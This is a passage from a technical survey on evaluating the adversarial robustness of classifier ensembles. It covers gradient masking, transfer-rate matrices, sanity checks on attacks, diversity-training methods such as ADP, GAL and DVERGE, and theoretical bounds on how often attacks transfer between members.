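One cause of tiny gradients is extreme confidence. A classifier's last layer gives each class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct class's entry. If two classes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the first is correct, the gradient is (−0.1, 0.1). Both numbers shrink towards zero as the correct class's probability approaches 1.

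PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can still change the image when the gradient is tiny, but it stops when rounding makes the gradient exactly zero. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so once the correct class's logit leads every other by more than about 104, the wrong classes' probabilities round to 0. The gradient is then zero for every pixel, and PGD leaves the image unchanged at this step and every later one.

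*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in networks that tell filled bubbles on ballot papers from empty ones. One ResNet-20 gave the correct class a confidence of 1.0 and the other class 0.0. On all 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles in the test, the gradient was exactly zero at PGD's first step. A smaller network gave the wrong class an average confidence of about 10⁻²¹ on empty bubbles, and none of those 500 had a zero gradient. The paper avoids zero gradients by using a modified loss based on differences between the scores.

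Operations such as rounding pixel values can also produce zero gradients, for the same reason that a majority vote does.

If a member randomly alters its input or switches off some of its neurons on every run, each gradient describes a slightly different network from the one that will classify the adversarial example. Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that dropped neurons at random. By combining gradients from ten runs at each step and fixing a numerical fault, they reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031.

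Even a correct gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of an image. If the loss rises and falls sharply over distances shorter than a PGD step, the direction of steepest increase is a poor guide to where the loss is high, and PGD can get stuck on a small local peak. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss of their target over a two-dimensional slice of the input space and found a surface full of spikes. When they held the defence's randomness fixed, the surface became much smoother, so randomness had caused most of the spikes. (The rule for combining the layers also masked gradients.)

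### Comparing each column with its diagonal entry

The matrix can help detect these faults. An example made against member i within the budget is also a permitted attack on member j, so a perfect white-box attack on member j would succeed on every input where a transferred example does. If a transfer rate is higher than the self-attack rate in the same column, the white-box attack has missed some adversarial examples.

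A transfer rate must be compared with the self-attack rate in its column, because both measure attacks on the same member. If it is higher than the self-attack rate in its row, as in the OPS attack on ConvNeXt-B described earlier, that may only mean that the tested member is easier to fool than the source.

Averages can hide missed examples, so Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend comparing attacks input by input. The stored results make this easy. With w_ij(n) as defined earlier, the share of inputs on which member j is vulnerable is at least

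(1/N) · Σₙ maxᵢ w_ij(n).

For example, suppose that on 1,000 images a member's self-attack rate is 40% and the only transfer rate in its column is 25%. These averages look normal, but if 100 of the 250 successful transfers are on images where the self-attack failed, the member is vulnerable on at least 50% of the images.

Athalye and colleagues used a comparison like this on thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Its designers reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack and 67% on examples transferred from an adversarially trained network, though transferred examples should not be more effective than a white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues then computed gradients using a smooth approximation of the encoding, and accuracy fell to 30%.

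The eight-member ADP ensemble mentioned in the discussion of control rows showed the same warning sign at a budget of 0.02, with 4.9% accuracy under direct attack and 0.4% under transfer. The sign was absent at 0.01, where the direct attack was stronger, with 12.7% accuracy compared with 21.2% under transfer. But a later re-evaluation of another ADP ensemble showed that PGD can overestimate the robustness of such ensembles at that budget too.

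A column without a reversal is therefore weak evidence that the self-attack worked, especially when transfer is low. Suppose a member is vulnerable on 95% of inputs, but masking limits its self-attack success rate to 30%. The fault is obvious if the other members' examples fool it 60% of the time, but the column looks normal if they fool it 5% of the time. Training that reduces transfer between members also makes this test less sensitive.

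### Single-step adversarial training

Training can produce gradient masking unintentionally. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) studied networks trained on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step. The network's weights determine both how it classifies these examples and how harmful they are, so training can reduce the loss either by making the network resist every perturbation within the budget or by reshaping the loss around each image so that a single step produces a weak example. Under the second solution, which the researchers call a degenerate minimum, stronger adversarial examples still exist within the budget.

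In a standard Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet, a single-step attack produced on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached. In an adversarially trained version, it produced 7%. The gradient had not vanished, since its average size was 0.17 in the adversarially trained network and 0.10 in the standard one, but it had become a worse guide to the loss across the rest of the allowed range of perturbations.

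The researchers also measured transfer between models, using a single-step attack with a budget of 16/256. The table below gives part of their matrix, with source models in the rows. The entries are error rates that include ordinary mistakes, so the first row gives the error on unaltered images for comparison.

| Measured error rates | Tried on Inception v3 | Tried on Inception v3, adversarially trained | Tried on Inception-ResNet | Tried on Inception-ResNet, adversarially trained |
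|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| Made against Inception v3 | 69.6% | 35.6% | 38.0% | 30.3% |
| Made against Inception v3, adversarially trained | 36.4% | 26.6% | 30.8% | 25.7% |
| Made against Inception-ResNet | 42.1% | 35.2% | 50.7% | 30.6% |
| Made against Inception-ResNet, adversarially trained | 35.1% | 35.9% | 31.9% | 21.4% |

The white-box attack is the strongest in the column for the two standard networks, as expected, but the weakest for the two adversarially trained networks. Removing ordinary mistakes with the formula given earlier makes the reversal clearer. The white-box attack fooled the adversarially trained Inception v3 on about 6% of the images the network had classified correctly, while transferred examples fooled it on 17% to 18%. For the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet, the rates were 2% for the white-box attack and 7%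 to 13% for transferred examples.

Masking also affects the rows. Examples made against the standard Inception-ResNet gave the standard Inception v3 an error rate of 42.1%, but examples made against the two adversarially trained networks gave it only 36.4% and 35.1%. A masked member can thus make an ensemble look better because it appears robust on the diagonal and the other members appear to resist its examples.

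Adding a random step to the attack exposed much of the hidden weakness. Tramèr and colleagues spent half of the perturbation budget on a random step and the rest on one gradient step, which raised the adversarially trained Inception v3's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without the random one raised it only to 58.3%, which means that, near the original image, a random direction was more useful to the attack than this network's gradient.

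PGD with a random start and many steps avoids this problem. But adding the random step to single-step training did not produce general robustness. An MNIST network trained this way was over 90% accurate under the attack used in training but only 18.0% accurate under 20-step PGD. If the diagonal had been measured only with the training attack, this network would have looked robust.

### Checks on a suspicious diagonal

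The ADP re-evaluation in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows how much the attack's settings can matter. Pang and colleagues had used ten PGD steps, each a tenth of the budget. That is just enough to move a pixel value from its original level to the limit, and too little if the random start puts it on the wrong side. They reported 48.4% accuracy for their strongest ensemble at a budget of 0.01. The re-evaluation changed the attack as follows:

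| Change to the attack | Ensemble accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Repeats of that attack | 0% |

The other attack starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves towards the original along the boundary between correct and incorrect predictions.

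**More steps and restarts.** Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that doubling the number of steps does not raise the success rate, and they report that at least ten random starts work well. If the result is stable, the attack probably did not stop too early or have an unlucky start, but it may still fail for other reasons. In the ADP test, PGD gained nothing beyond 250 steps but still missed adversarial examples on 10% of the images. An attack with zero gradients also gives a stable result, however many steps it takes.

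With no limit on how much an attack can change an image, its success rate should eventually reach 100%. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so on ten equally common classes the self-attack rate should be at least 90%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes an ensemble whose reported accuracy at this budget was still nearly 40%, because the chain of functions between the members' outputs and the loss was numerically unstable. Simplifying the chain and strengthening the attack reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to under 5%.

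Passing this check rules out an attack that fails at every distance, but gradients close to the original image can still be useless. On the defence that Zhang and colleagues examined, an unbounded attack aimed at the label "cat" produced an image with cat-like features, but gradient masking still weakened attacks limited to perturbations of 8/255.

**Attacks without gradients.** Some attacks estimate the gradient from changes in the model's confidence, and others use only the predicted label. Both should normally do worse than PGD, so any input on which they succeed and PGD fails deserves a closer look. Label-only attacks are slower but are not affected by extreme confidence values. Carlini and colleagues caution that both kinds can need more than 100,000 queries and that those available in 2019 did poorly on randomised models. They also suggest random search, a simpler test that tries a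 few hundred thousand random perturbations on each of about a hundred images. If it finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, the PGD attack needs improvement.

For a member with random components, Carlini and colleagues advise first attacking it with the random choices fixed. If the attack still fails, randomness isn't the only obstacle. If it succeeds, the next test is to restore the randomness and average the gradient over several runs at each step. Zhang and colleagues found that using too few runs made their attack much weaker, but that using more than 100 per step brought no consistent gain.

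**Planted adversarial examples.** Zimmermann and colleagues devised a test with a known answer. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Sample some random perturbations well inside the budget and others exactly at its limit.
2. Keep the whole network except the last layer, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups without error. Skip the image if this is impossible.
3. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on the modified network.

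The unaltered image belongs to the first group, so every sample at the limit is now an adversarial example. An attack that often fails to find one is too weak to support a claim of robustness. The pass mark was 95%, and a random search was also run to make sure the task was not too easy.

Of the thirteen published evaluations examined, eleven failed. In one case, the attack found an adversarial example only 4% of the time. The code had left part of the network in training mode during the attack. Fixing this and increasing PGD from 20 steps to 75 raised the success rate to 100%. The corrected attack reduced the defence's accuracy from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

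The test can miss errors outside the attack. One evaluation passed it even though its attack moved images away from the network's predicted label instead of the correct one, which sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. That error would do no harm in a matrix limited to images that every member classifies correctly, because the two labels are the same for those images.

The choice of software library also affects the result. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, tested 102 attacks and scored each by how close it came to the best result from all of them across a range of budgets. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A low diagonal is therefore a reason to repeat the attack with a second implementation.

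No standard set of checks covers every case. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) cites AutoAttack, a fixed collection of complementary attacks that needs no tuning, as a response to unreliable evaluations. But Zhang and colleagues warn that AutoAttack alone is not enough, because it does not adapt to a defence's unusual parts. The literature review *Auto-ART* (2026) concludes that no single procedure yet handles gradient masking across deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agent-based systems.

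### When every row comes from the same failing attack

The column comparison works only if at least one other row contains effective examples. Suppose all three members of an ensemble are so confident that PGD finds only zero gradients. The images in every row then have little more than random noise added, and all nine entries are close to zero. Three robust members would produce the same matrix, so no calculation on the entries can distinguish the two cases. Storing the results for each input doesn't help, because there are no successful transfers to compare.

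Similar training can hide a fault in this way even when the attacks partly work. The warning about the eight-member ADP ensemble came from examples made against ordinary ensembles. When Yang and colleagues ran a separate test with examples from other ADP ensembles, accuracy at the same budget was 5.6%, slightly higher than under direct attack, and the warning disappeared. But attacks between members with the same fault do sometimes reveal it. In the matrix of Tramèr and colleagues, each adversarially trained network did worse on the other's examples than on its own.

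A matrix with low entries everywhere therefore needs at least one row from a source known to work. Carlini and colleagues suggest using an undefended model as similar as possible to the defended one, along with a strong adversarially trained model. If adversarial examples from these models also fail, the members may be robust, or the examples may not transfer. The planted-example test does not depend on transfer, so it can then be run on each member separately.

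## What high and low off-diagonal rates indicate

Transfer rates can be high throughout a matrix, high within one group of members, much higher in one direction than in the other, or close to zero throughout. Each pattern suggests something different about how the members fail. The clearest measured examples come from Yang and colleagues, who trained ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks (a small convolutional design) on CIFAR-10 using one of three methods, ADP, GAL or DVERGE. Each method is designed to make the members differ in a different way.

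### How ADP, GAL and DVERGE train for diversity

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) acts on the probabilities that members give to wrong classes. For each training image, Pang and colleagues scale each member's list of wrong-class probabilities to length 1 and use the lists as the columns of a matrix M. The diversity score is det(MᵀM), which is 1 when the lists are all at right angles and 0 when two of them are identical. Training rewards a high score and some uncertainty in the averaged prediction, because without that uncertainty the members would end up giving the wrong classes no probability. Ideally, with three members and ten classes, each member spreads its leftover probability over three of the nine wrong classes, and no two members share any of them.

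GAL, the gradient alignment loss of Kariyappa and Qureshi, acts on input gradients. If two members' gradients point the same way, a perturbation that raises one member's loss will probably raise the other's too. The method computes the cosine similarity of each pair of gradients, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and adds a penalty to the training loss:

GAL = log Σ exp(cos(g_a, g_b)), summed over all pairs of members a and b.

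This penalty is a smooth but loose approximation of the highest similarity in the ensemble. Similarities of 0.9, 0 and 0 among three members give a penalty of 1.50, while three similarities of 0.3 give 1.40. The penalty for one closely aligned pair is therefore only slightly higher than the penalty for mild alignment between all pairs.

DVERGE trains each ensemble member on images altered to fool the other members. For example, it may alter a photograph of a cat, within a set limit, until a hidden layer of member 1 responds to it almost as it does to a photograph of a ship. Member 1 will then tend to classify the altered photograph as a ship, although it still looks like a cat. DVERGE trains members 2 and 3 on this photograph with the label "cat". Unlike a network in adversarial training, a DVERGE member is never trained on examples made against itself, so it can keep its own weaknesses as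 long as the others do not share them.

### Four patterns in measured matrices

When the off-diagonal rates are all high, the members share most of their weaknesses, and a vote among them gives little protection. At a budget of 0.03, for example, 60% to 70% of the successful attacks on one ADP member also fooled another. If 65% of the examples that fool member 1 also fool member 2, and 65% also fool member 3, then at least 30% of them fool all three.

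Adding members of the same kind should not help much either, and the results for ADP ensembles are consistent with this. On examples made against outside ensembles at a budget of 0.01, they were 20.9% accurate with three members, 21.8% with five and 21.2% with eight. DVERGE ensembles did gain from extra members. At a budget of 0.03, their accuracy rose from 51.0% with three members to 65.0% with eight.

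Pang and colleagues had drawn a more favourable conclusion about ADP from their matrices, which showed much less transfer between ADP members than between ordinarily trained ones. They used a budget of 0.05, which should make transfer easier, so the budget can't explain the disagreement. A difference in attack strength might explain it, if they used the same weak ten-step PGD as in their white-box tests. Yang and colleagues also trained their own ADP ensembles, which may have differed from the originals.

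A block of high entries marks members that an attacker can treat almost as one network. In the GAL ensemble, more than 80% of successful attacks transferred between the first and second members, while the third shared much less with them. The first two had separate weights and were trained with a penalty on aligned gradients, so neither measure guarantees different weaknesses. In a three-member ensemble, such a pair is a majority, and an attack on either member usually gives the attacker two votes. In a larger ensemble, a block of near-duplicates adds about as much protection as one member. The obvious remedy is to retrain or replace all but one of them and measure the matrix again.

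**Asymmetry.** A row with high entries belongs to a member whose adversarial examples often fool the others. This matters if an attacker might obtain one member but not the rest, for example because the defender built it from a public model. In the measured matrix of four adversarially trained classifiers given earlier, examples made against Swin-B fooled the other three models 7.6% of the time on average, compared with 6.4% for ConvNeXt-B, 4.8% for ViT-B and 4.5% for ResNet-50. Swin-B's lead comes mostly from one entry, its 13.6% success rate on ViT-B.

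That entry is also part of an asymmetric pair, since examples made against ViT-B fooled Swin-B only 5.4% of the time. Examples made against Swin-B might transfer unusually well, or ViT-B might be easier to fool. Examples made against ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B 8.4% of the time and Swin-B 3.6%, a ratio of 2.3, close to the ratio of 2.5 within the pair. For examples made against ConvNeXt-B, the ratio was 1.5. Much of the asymmetry therefore probably comes from ViT-B being easier to fool.

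Off-diagonal rates that are **near zero throughout** indicate that attacks on one member mostly fail against the others, at least for the attack and budget tested. Of the examples that fooled one DVERGE member, only 3% to 6% fooled another. If a majority vote decided the outcome, at most about 12% of the successful attacks on one member could change it. The DVERGE ensembles average probabilities instead, so only the column for the whole ensemble shows how often one fooled member changes the outcome.

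Low rates can also come from masked gradients or from an attack that transfers poorly. Members trained with DVERGE are at particular risk of learning to resist only one another's examples, because DVERGE's training objective is very close to what the matrix measures.

### Why the average can hide a bad pair

Yang and colleagues summarise transfer within an ensemble by averaging over all pairs of members. The average works well when the entries are similar, as they are for three DVERGE members, but it worked badly for one of their five-member ensembles.

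This ensemble came from an attempt to reduce transfer further. DVERGE's training budget limits how far it may alter the training images and is separate from the budget of the attack used for testing. With three members, raising the training budget from 0.03 to 0.07 reduced transfer from 8–10% to 3–6%. With five members and a training budget of 0.07, transfer fell between most pairs, but 79% of examples made against the second member fooled the fourth, and 48% of those made against the fourth fooled the second.

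The more members an ensemble has, the less one pair with high transfer rates raises the off-diagonal average. A five-member matrix has 20 off-diagonal entries. If the two entries for one pair averaged about 64% and the other 18 were all 5%, the overall average would be 10.9%, which looks like slightly higher transfer between all members. In an eight-member ensemble, with 56 off-diagonal entries, the same pair would raise the average from 5% to only 7.1%.

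The accuracy of these ensembles suggests that bad pairs matter. The table compares training budgets of 0.05 and 0.07. The outside attacks had a budget of 0.03, and the white-box attacks had a budget of 0.01.

| Ensemble and training budget | Accuracy under outside attack | Accuracy under white-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Three members, 0.05 | 26.6% | 32.3% |
| Three members, 0.07 | 53.2% | 40.0% |
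| Five members, 0.05 | 57.2% | 48.9% |
| Five members, 0.07 | 66.5% | 42.3% |
| Eight members, 0.05 | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Eight members, 0.07 | 71.3% | 52.4% |

With three members, the larger training budget improved accuracy under both outside attack and white-box attack. With five and eight members, accuracy rose under outside attack but fell under white-box attack, and some pairs became highly vulnerable to attacks on each other. The researchers suspect that these pairs caused the fall but did not test this. One possible test is to remove one member of such a pair and repeat the white-box attack.

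A paper should report the highest off-diagonal rate and the pair of members it belongs to, as well as the average. Row averages are also useful, because a member whose adversarial examples transfer moderately well to all the others can be a better starting point for an attacker than either member of the worst pair.

Even a complete matrix doesn't show how often three or more members fail on the same input. Suppose every example made against member 1 fools it, 30% of them fool member 2, and 30% fool member 3. All three members fail together on 30% of the examples if the same ones fool members 2 and 3, but on none if no example fools both. The matrix is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the results for each input.

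### Transfer rates and robust accuracy

Yang and colleagues also measured each whole ensemble's accuracy under attack. The outside attacks are those described earlier, with 30 adversarial versions of each image. The white-box attack is a joint attack that ran PGD on the ensemble using the gradients of all its members. The table gives accuracies for three-member ensembles at a budget of 0.03.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Outside attack, ordinary substitutes | Outside attack, substitutes with the same defence | White-box attack |
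|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ADP | 92.8% | 0% | 1.4% | 0% |
| GAL | 88.3% | 39.8% | 13.8% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 23.8% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 73.2% | not tested | 48.2% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 81.4% | 75.3% | not tested | 44.1% |

Among the three diversity methods, low transfer predicted better results under outside attack. DVERGE had the lowest transfer and the highest accuracy, whether the attacker used ordinary substitutes or trained them with the same defence. However, the attack was much more effective with same-defence substitutes, which more than halved DVERGE's accuracy compared with ordinary ones. An ensemble can therefore look robust partly because it differs from the substitute networks used in the test.

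The first two of GAL's three members were extremely vulnerable to each other's adversarial examples, yet the ensemble was still 39.8% accurate against examples made on ordinary substitute networks, while ADP was at 0%. Those two members evidently shared many weaknesses with each other but fewer with ordinary networks. The off-diagonal entries measure only the weaknesses members share with each other, so they can't replace a row of examples from outside the ensemble.

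Low transfer rates did not predict an ensemble's accuracy under outside attack. A three-member DVERGE ensemble with a training budget of 0.03 had transfer rates of only 8% to 10%, but its accuracy was 4.2%. Raising the training budget to 0.07 reduced transfer rates by about five percentage points and increased accuracy to 53.2%. Someone who saw only the two transfer matrices might have called both ensembles diverse and expected similar accuracy.

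Even the better ensemble's members must share many weaknesses that do not appear in the matrix. The outside attacks fooled that ensemble on about 44% of the images it had classified correctly, by the correction formula given earlier. The transfer rates of 3% to 6% come from a milder test, which used one source member and one example per image. The outside attacker had 30 examples per image, made with several methods against ensembles of up to eight networks.

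Low off-diagonal rates can be most misleading about white-box robustness. DVERGE almost eliminated transfer between its members, but its white-box accuracy was 2.2%, compared with 48.2% for adversarial training. With eight members, its accuracy rose only to 10.7%. An attacker who can optimise against all the members at once does not have to rely on transfer between them.

Diversity helped more against smaller perturbations. At a budget of 0.01, DVERGE was 37.4% accurate under white-box attack, about four times as accurate as ADP or GAL, although adversarial training reached 69.1%. Under outside attacks from ordinary substitute models at the same budget, DVERGE was more accurate than adversarial training (83.2% against 76.3%) because it had lost much less accuracy on unaltered images. At a budget of 0.02, adversarial training was more accurate under these attacks (74.8% against 69.7%).

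Within DVERGE, less transfer did not always mean more robustness. The late-layer version discussed earlier had less transfer between members than the early-layer one, but its white-box accuracy at 0.01 was 31.0%, compared with 39.3% for the early-layer version. The early-layer members were individually more robust, which more than offset the extra transfer. The diagonal and off-diagonal entries therefore need to be read together.

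Adding DVERGE to adversarial training made the ensemble more accurate on unaltered images and slightly more accurate under outside attack, but 4.1 percentage points less accurate under white-box attack at 0.03. Yang and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, since a network that learns more features of one kind has less room for the other.

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested GAL only against outside attackers, the threat it was designed for. On five-member ResNet-20 ensembles at a budget of 0.03, the strongest of their five attacks reduced accuracy to 8.6% for an ordinary ensemble and 50.0% for the GAL ensemble. When Yang and colleagues later attacked their own five-member GAL ensemble directly at the same budget, its accuracy fell to 0.5%.

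### Recent studies and joint attacks

Because a joint attack can give such a different result, it matters whether a study that reports transfer also reports a joint attack. Recent studies vary considerably in this.

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) shows how little a group with shared weaknesses can gain from voting, although it includes no joint attack. It studies network intrusion detectors, which label traffic records as malicious or normal. The attacker alters malicious records until they pass as normal. Alatawi made examples against one neural network with eight attack methods and tried them on fifteen detectors, including decision trees and linear models, which amounts to one row of a matrix for each method. On average, 56% of the examples evaded an individual detector (the abstract gives 41%).

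The study then combined nine of the detectors that had done best on unaltered traffic. Majority voting let 60% of the examples through, averaging the probabilities let 55% through, and a model trained to combine the outputs let 52% through. Those rates are close to the average for a single detector, but that average includes some detectors that miss many malicious records even without an attack, one of them 57%. The nine chosen members each missed only 2% to 9% without an attack, so nearly all of the ensembles' failures came from the attack.

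The averages also combine attack methods with very different success rates. PGD examples evaded the ensembles 98% of the time, but examples from one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for very small changes, evaded them only 9% of the time. A matrix built with the second method would have made the same detectors look diverse.

Adversarial training combined with an ensemble reduced the average evasion rate to 3%. But the training examples came from the same source network and eight methods as the test examples, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the new ensemble would resist an attacker who targets it. Alatawi also limits the claim to the transfer setting tested.

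In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) attacked the members of a five-network ensemble one at a time and measured the success rate across the ensemble. CEAR trains each member with a different amount of random noise and adds noise again at prediction time. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the attacks succeeded 46.00% of the time, compared with 60.10% for SWEEN, an earlier noise-based ensemble. A single figure can't show whether attacks transfer much more often between one pair of members than between the others. The noise at prediction time is also meant to make gradients less useful, so part of the reduction may come from weaker attacks on each source member.

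The paper's main experiments include no joint attack, but they do report certified accuracy, the share of images for which the method can guarantee, with high statistical confidence, that no perturbation up to a given ℓ2 size changes a correct prediction. This guarantee is stronger evidence than any transfer rate because it applies to the whole ensemble and to every attack, including joint ones, but it covers far fewer images. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 can have an ℓ2 size of up to 1.66. In the version of CEAR with the best results at that distance, certified accuracy was 15% at a radius of 1.5 and 10% at 1.75. A joint attack might do much less damage than those figures allow for, but the transfer test can't measure how much less.

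*Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT) and reports a full matrix. When CEAT trains one of three members, it gives more weight to images on which the other two disagree, because the third member can decide the outcome on those images. Attack success rates are lower for CEAT than for the earlier methods, both on and off the diagonal. Because all these ensembles used adversarial training, a low transfer rate may partly reflect how rarely the attack fooled its source, as in the worked example of a robust source member.

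Li and colleagues also report white-box accuracy for whole ensembles at a budget of 0.031. The more robust of two CEAT versions was 59.25% accurate under 20-step PGD and 51.75% under AutoAttack. DVERGE, here combined with adversarial training, was 48.72% and 44.27% accurate. The paper defines an attack on the averaged output and uses it in training, but doesn't state whether the white-box tests used it too. If they did, they were joint attacks, and their results support the ranking in the matrix. Accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than under PGD by 7.5 percentage points for CEAT and about 4.5 for DVERGE, so PGD, the weaker attack, overstates CEAT's advantage.

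*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite combination, a joint attack but no matrix. It is designed to protect the object detectors of self-driving cars against printed patches that hide a stop sign. For every camera frame, it generates ten detectors from random numbers. Each detector has slightly different weights and its own way of shuffling the pixels within small blocks of the image, and it trains on images shuffled that way. This is meant to make a patch designed for one detector look different to the others.

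The researchers tested the two sources of diversity separately, using a patch made against the undefended detector. They accepted a detection from any of the ten detectors, so the attacker had to defeat nearly all of them at once.

| Detectors | Success rate of the patch |
|---|---|
| Undefended detector | 72.8% |
| Ten generated detectors, no added diversity | 70.5% |
| Different weights only | 61.3% |
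| Different pixel shuffling only | 49.8% |
| Different weights and pixel shuffling | 19.5% |

Members trained on differently transformed inputs thus shared many failures. With pixel shuffling alone, the patch, which was optimised on unshuffled images, still succeeded on about half of the frames. Some of those failures may be ordinary detection errors, since shuffling also reduced detection accuracy on images without patches. The patch's success rate fell sharply only when shuffling was combined with different weights.

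For the joint attack, Wu and colleagues optimised one patch against the undefended detector and several generated detectors. The attacker knew how AdROD worked but not the random numbers it would use for each frame. With two generated detectors, the success rate rose from 19.5% to as much as 25.7%. With ten, it fell to between 15.3% and 18.4%, depending on what else the attacker knew.

The researchers attribute the fall to the difficulty of finding one patch that works on many detectors. But an attacker with more knowledge could reuse the original patch, so a rate below 19.5% suggests that the optimisation did not find the best available patch. The undefended detector was also one of the targets, yet the patches made with ten generated detectors hid the sign from it on only 22% to 33% of frames, compared with 72.8% for the original patch. More optimisation steps or restarts might therefore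 raise the success rate above 25.7%.

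## What makes attacks transfer between members

For a very small step, the effect of an attack on another member depends only on the two members' input gradients. For larger perturbations, it also depends on the shape of each member's loss surface and how the attack searches for an adversarial example.

### A first-order estimate

Let g_i and g_j be the gradients of two members' losses at the same image, with an angle θ between them. An attacker takes a step of ℓ2 length ε along g_i, the direction in which member i's loss rises fastest. Close to the image both losses are nearly linear, so member i's loss rises by about ε‖g_i‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of a gradient. Member j's loss rises by about

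ε · ‖g_j‖ · cos θ.

Here cos θ is the cosine similarity that GAL penalises. If g_j has length 20 and ε is 0.1, a white-box step against member j raises its loss by 2. A step against another member, whose gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with g_j, raises member j's loss by 0.6.

The cosine is the same in both directions, but the gradient lengths can differ. To first order, any asymmetry between a pair of entries therefore comes from how easily each tested member's loss rises and how far it must rise before the prediction changes. This fits the earlier matrix of adversarially trained classifiers, where much of the asymmetry between Swin-B and ViT-B seemed to come from ViT-B being easier to fool.

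The estimate also shows why the budget matters. If a white-box step of length r is just enough to fool member j, a transferred step needs a length of about r / cos θ. An ordinary network may fail at a tenth of the budget, in which case a cosine of 0.1 is enough for transfer. That cosine is small, but it is about five times the magnitude typically found between two random directions among the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, which is about 0.02.

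Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attack uses only the signs of g_i, the gradient of member i's loss. It raises member j's loss most when these signs match those of g_j wherever g_j is large. If the signs match on pixel values that account for 60% of g_j's total absolute size and differ on the rest, the transferred step achieves, to first order, 60% − 40% = 20% of the increase in member j's loss that a white-box step would.

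*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2019) uses three measures: the size of the tested model's gradient, how closely that gradient aligns with the source model's, and how much the source's loss surface varies when the training data change. Attacks computed on a source with a highly variable loss surface follow directions specific to that network. Demontis, Melis and colleagues found that attacks from simpler, more strongly regularised sources generally transferred better.

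Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation for why separately trained networks have aligned gradients in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Images contain what they call non-robust features, patterns that help predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. Networks trained on similar data learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses one misleads every network that relies on it.

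"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether adversarial perturbations contain features that are useful for classification. It perturbed training images until a network assigned them to another class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new network on only these images. To a person, the images looked mislabelled. The new network still classified ordinary test images far better than chance, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. Architectures that learned more from such data were also easier to fool with examples made against the original network. DVERGE applies this idea by training each ensemble member to ignore features that the others rely on.

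Shared features explain why transfer is common, but they don't determine the transfer rate, because two members can learn the same feature and weigh it differently. In *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute failed transfers to differences in the models' decision boundaries and internal representations.

### The TRS theorems

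*TRS* extends the estimate to the whole budget with a lower and an upper bound on transfer. Both bounds concern the joint success rate defined earlier. They use two properties of the pair:

- **Gradient similarity, S**, is the cosine between the two loss gradients. The lower bound uses its smallest value over all inputs and labels, and the upper bound its largest.
- **Smoothness, β**, limits how fast a gradient can change. A network is β-smooth if moving the input by a distance d never changes its loss gradient by more than βd. A smaller β means a smoother network, and at β = 0 the loss is linear.

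The lower bound assumes that both members are β-smooth and that a targeted attack with an ℓ2 budget of ε succeeds on the source with probability at least 1 − α. The probability of transfer is then at least

(1 − α) − (η_i + η_j) − [ε(1 + α) + c_i(1 − α)] / (c_j + ε) − [ε(1 − α) / (c_j + ε)] · √(2 − 2S).

The η terms are the members' error rates on unaltered inputs. The c terms depend on how far each member's loss for the attacker's label has to move, relative to the size of its gradient. Only S compares the two members directly, so the expression has the form C − k√(1 − S). An effective attack on one accurate member must transfer to another at a minimum rate that rises as the gradients align. If the members become less smooth, C falls and k grows, so the guarantee weakens.

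The formula is too loose to predict an actual rate. *TRS* describes C as a positive constant, but consider two identical networks. S is 1 and every successful example transfers, yet c_i is then at least as large as c_j, and the formula gives zero or less. (The proof requires c_j + ε to be positive.)

The upper bound also assumes that no gradient is longer than B. The probability of transfer is at most

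(ξ_i + ξ_j) / [ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²],

where the ξ terms are the members' average losses on unaltered inputs and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either member has for the attacker's label on any input. The budget must be small enough to keep the denominator positive.

When two members' gradients point in different directions, the best compromise for a single perturbation is to bisect the angle between them. Its progress along each gradient is √((1 + S)/2) of the maximum, where S is the cosine of that angle. This is 100% for identical directions and still 71% for orthogonal ones.

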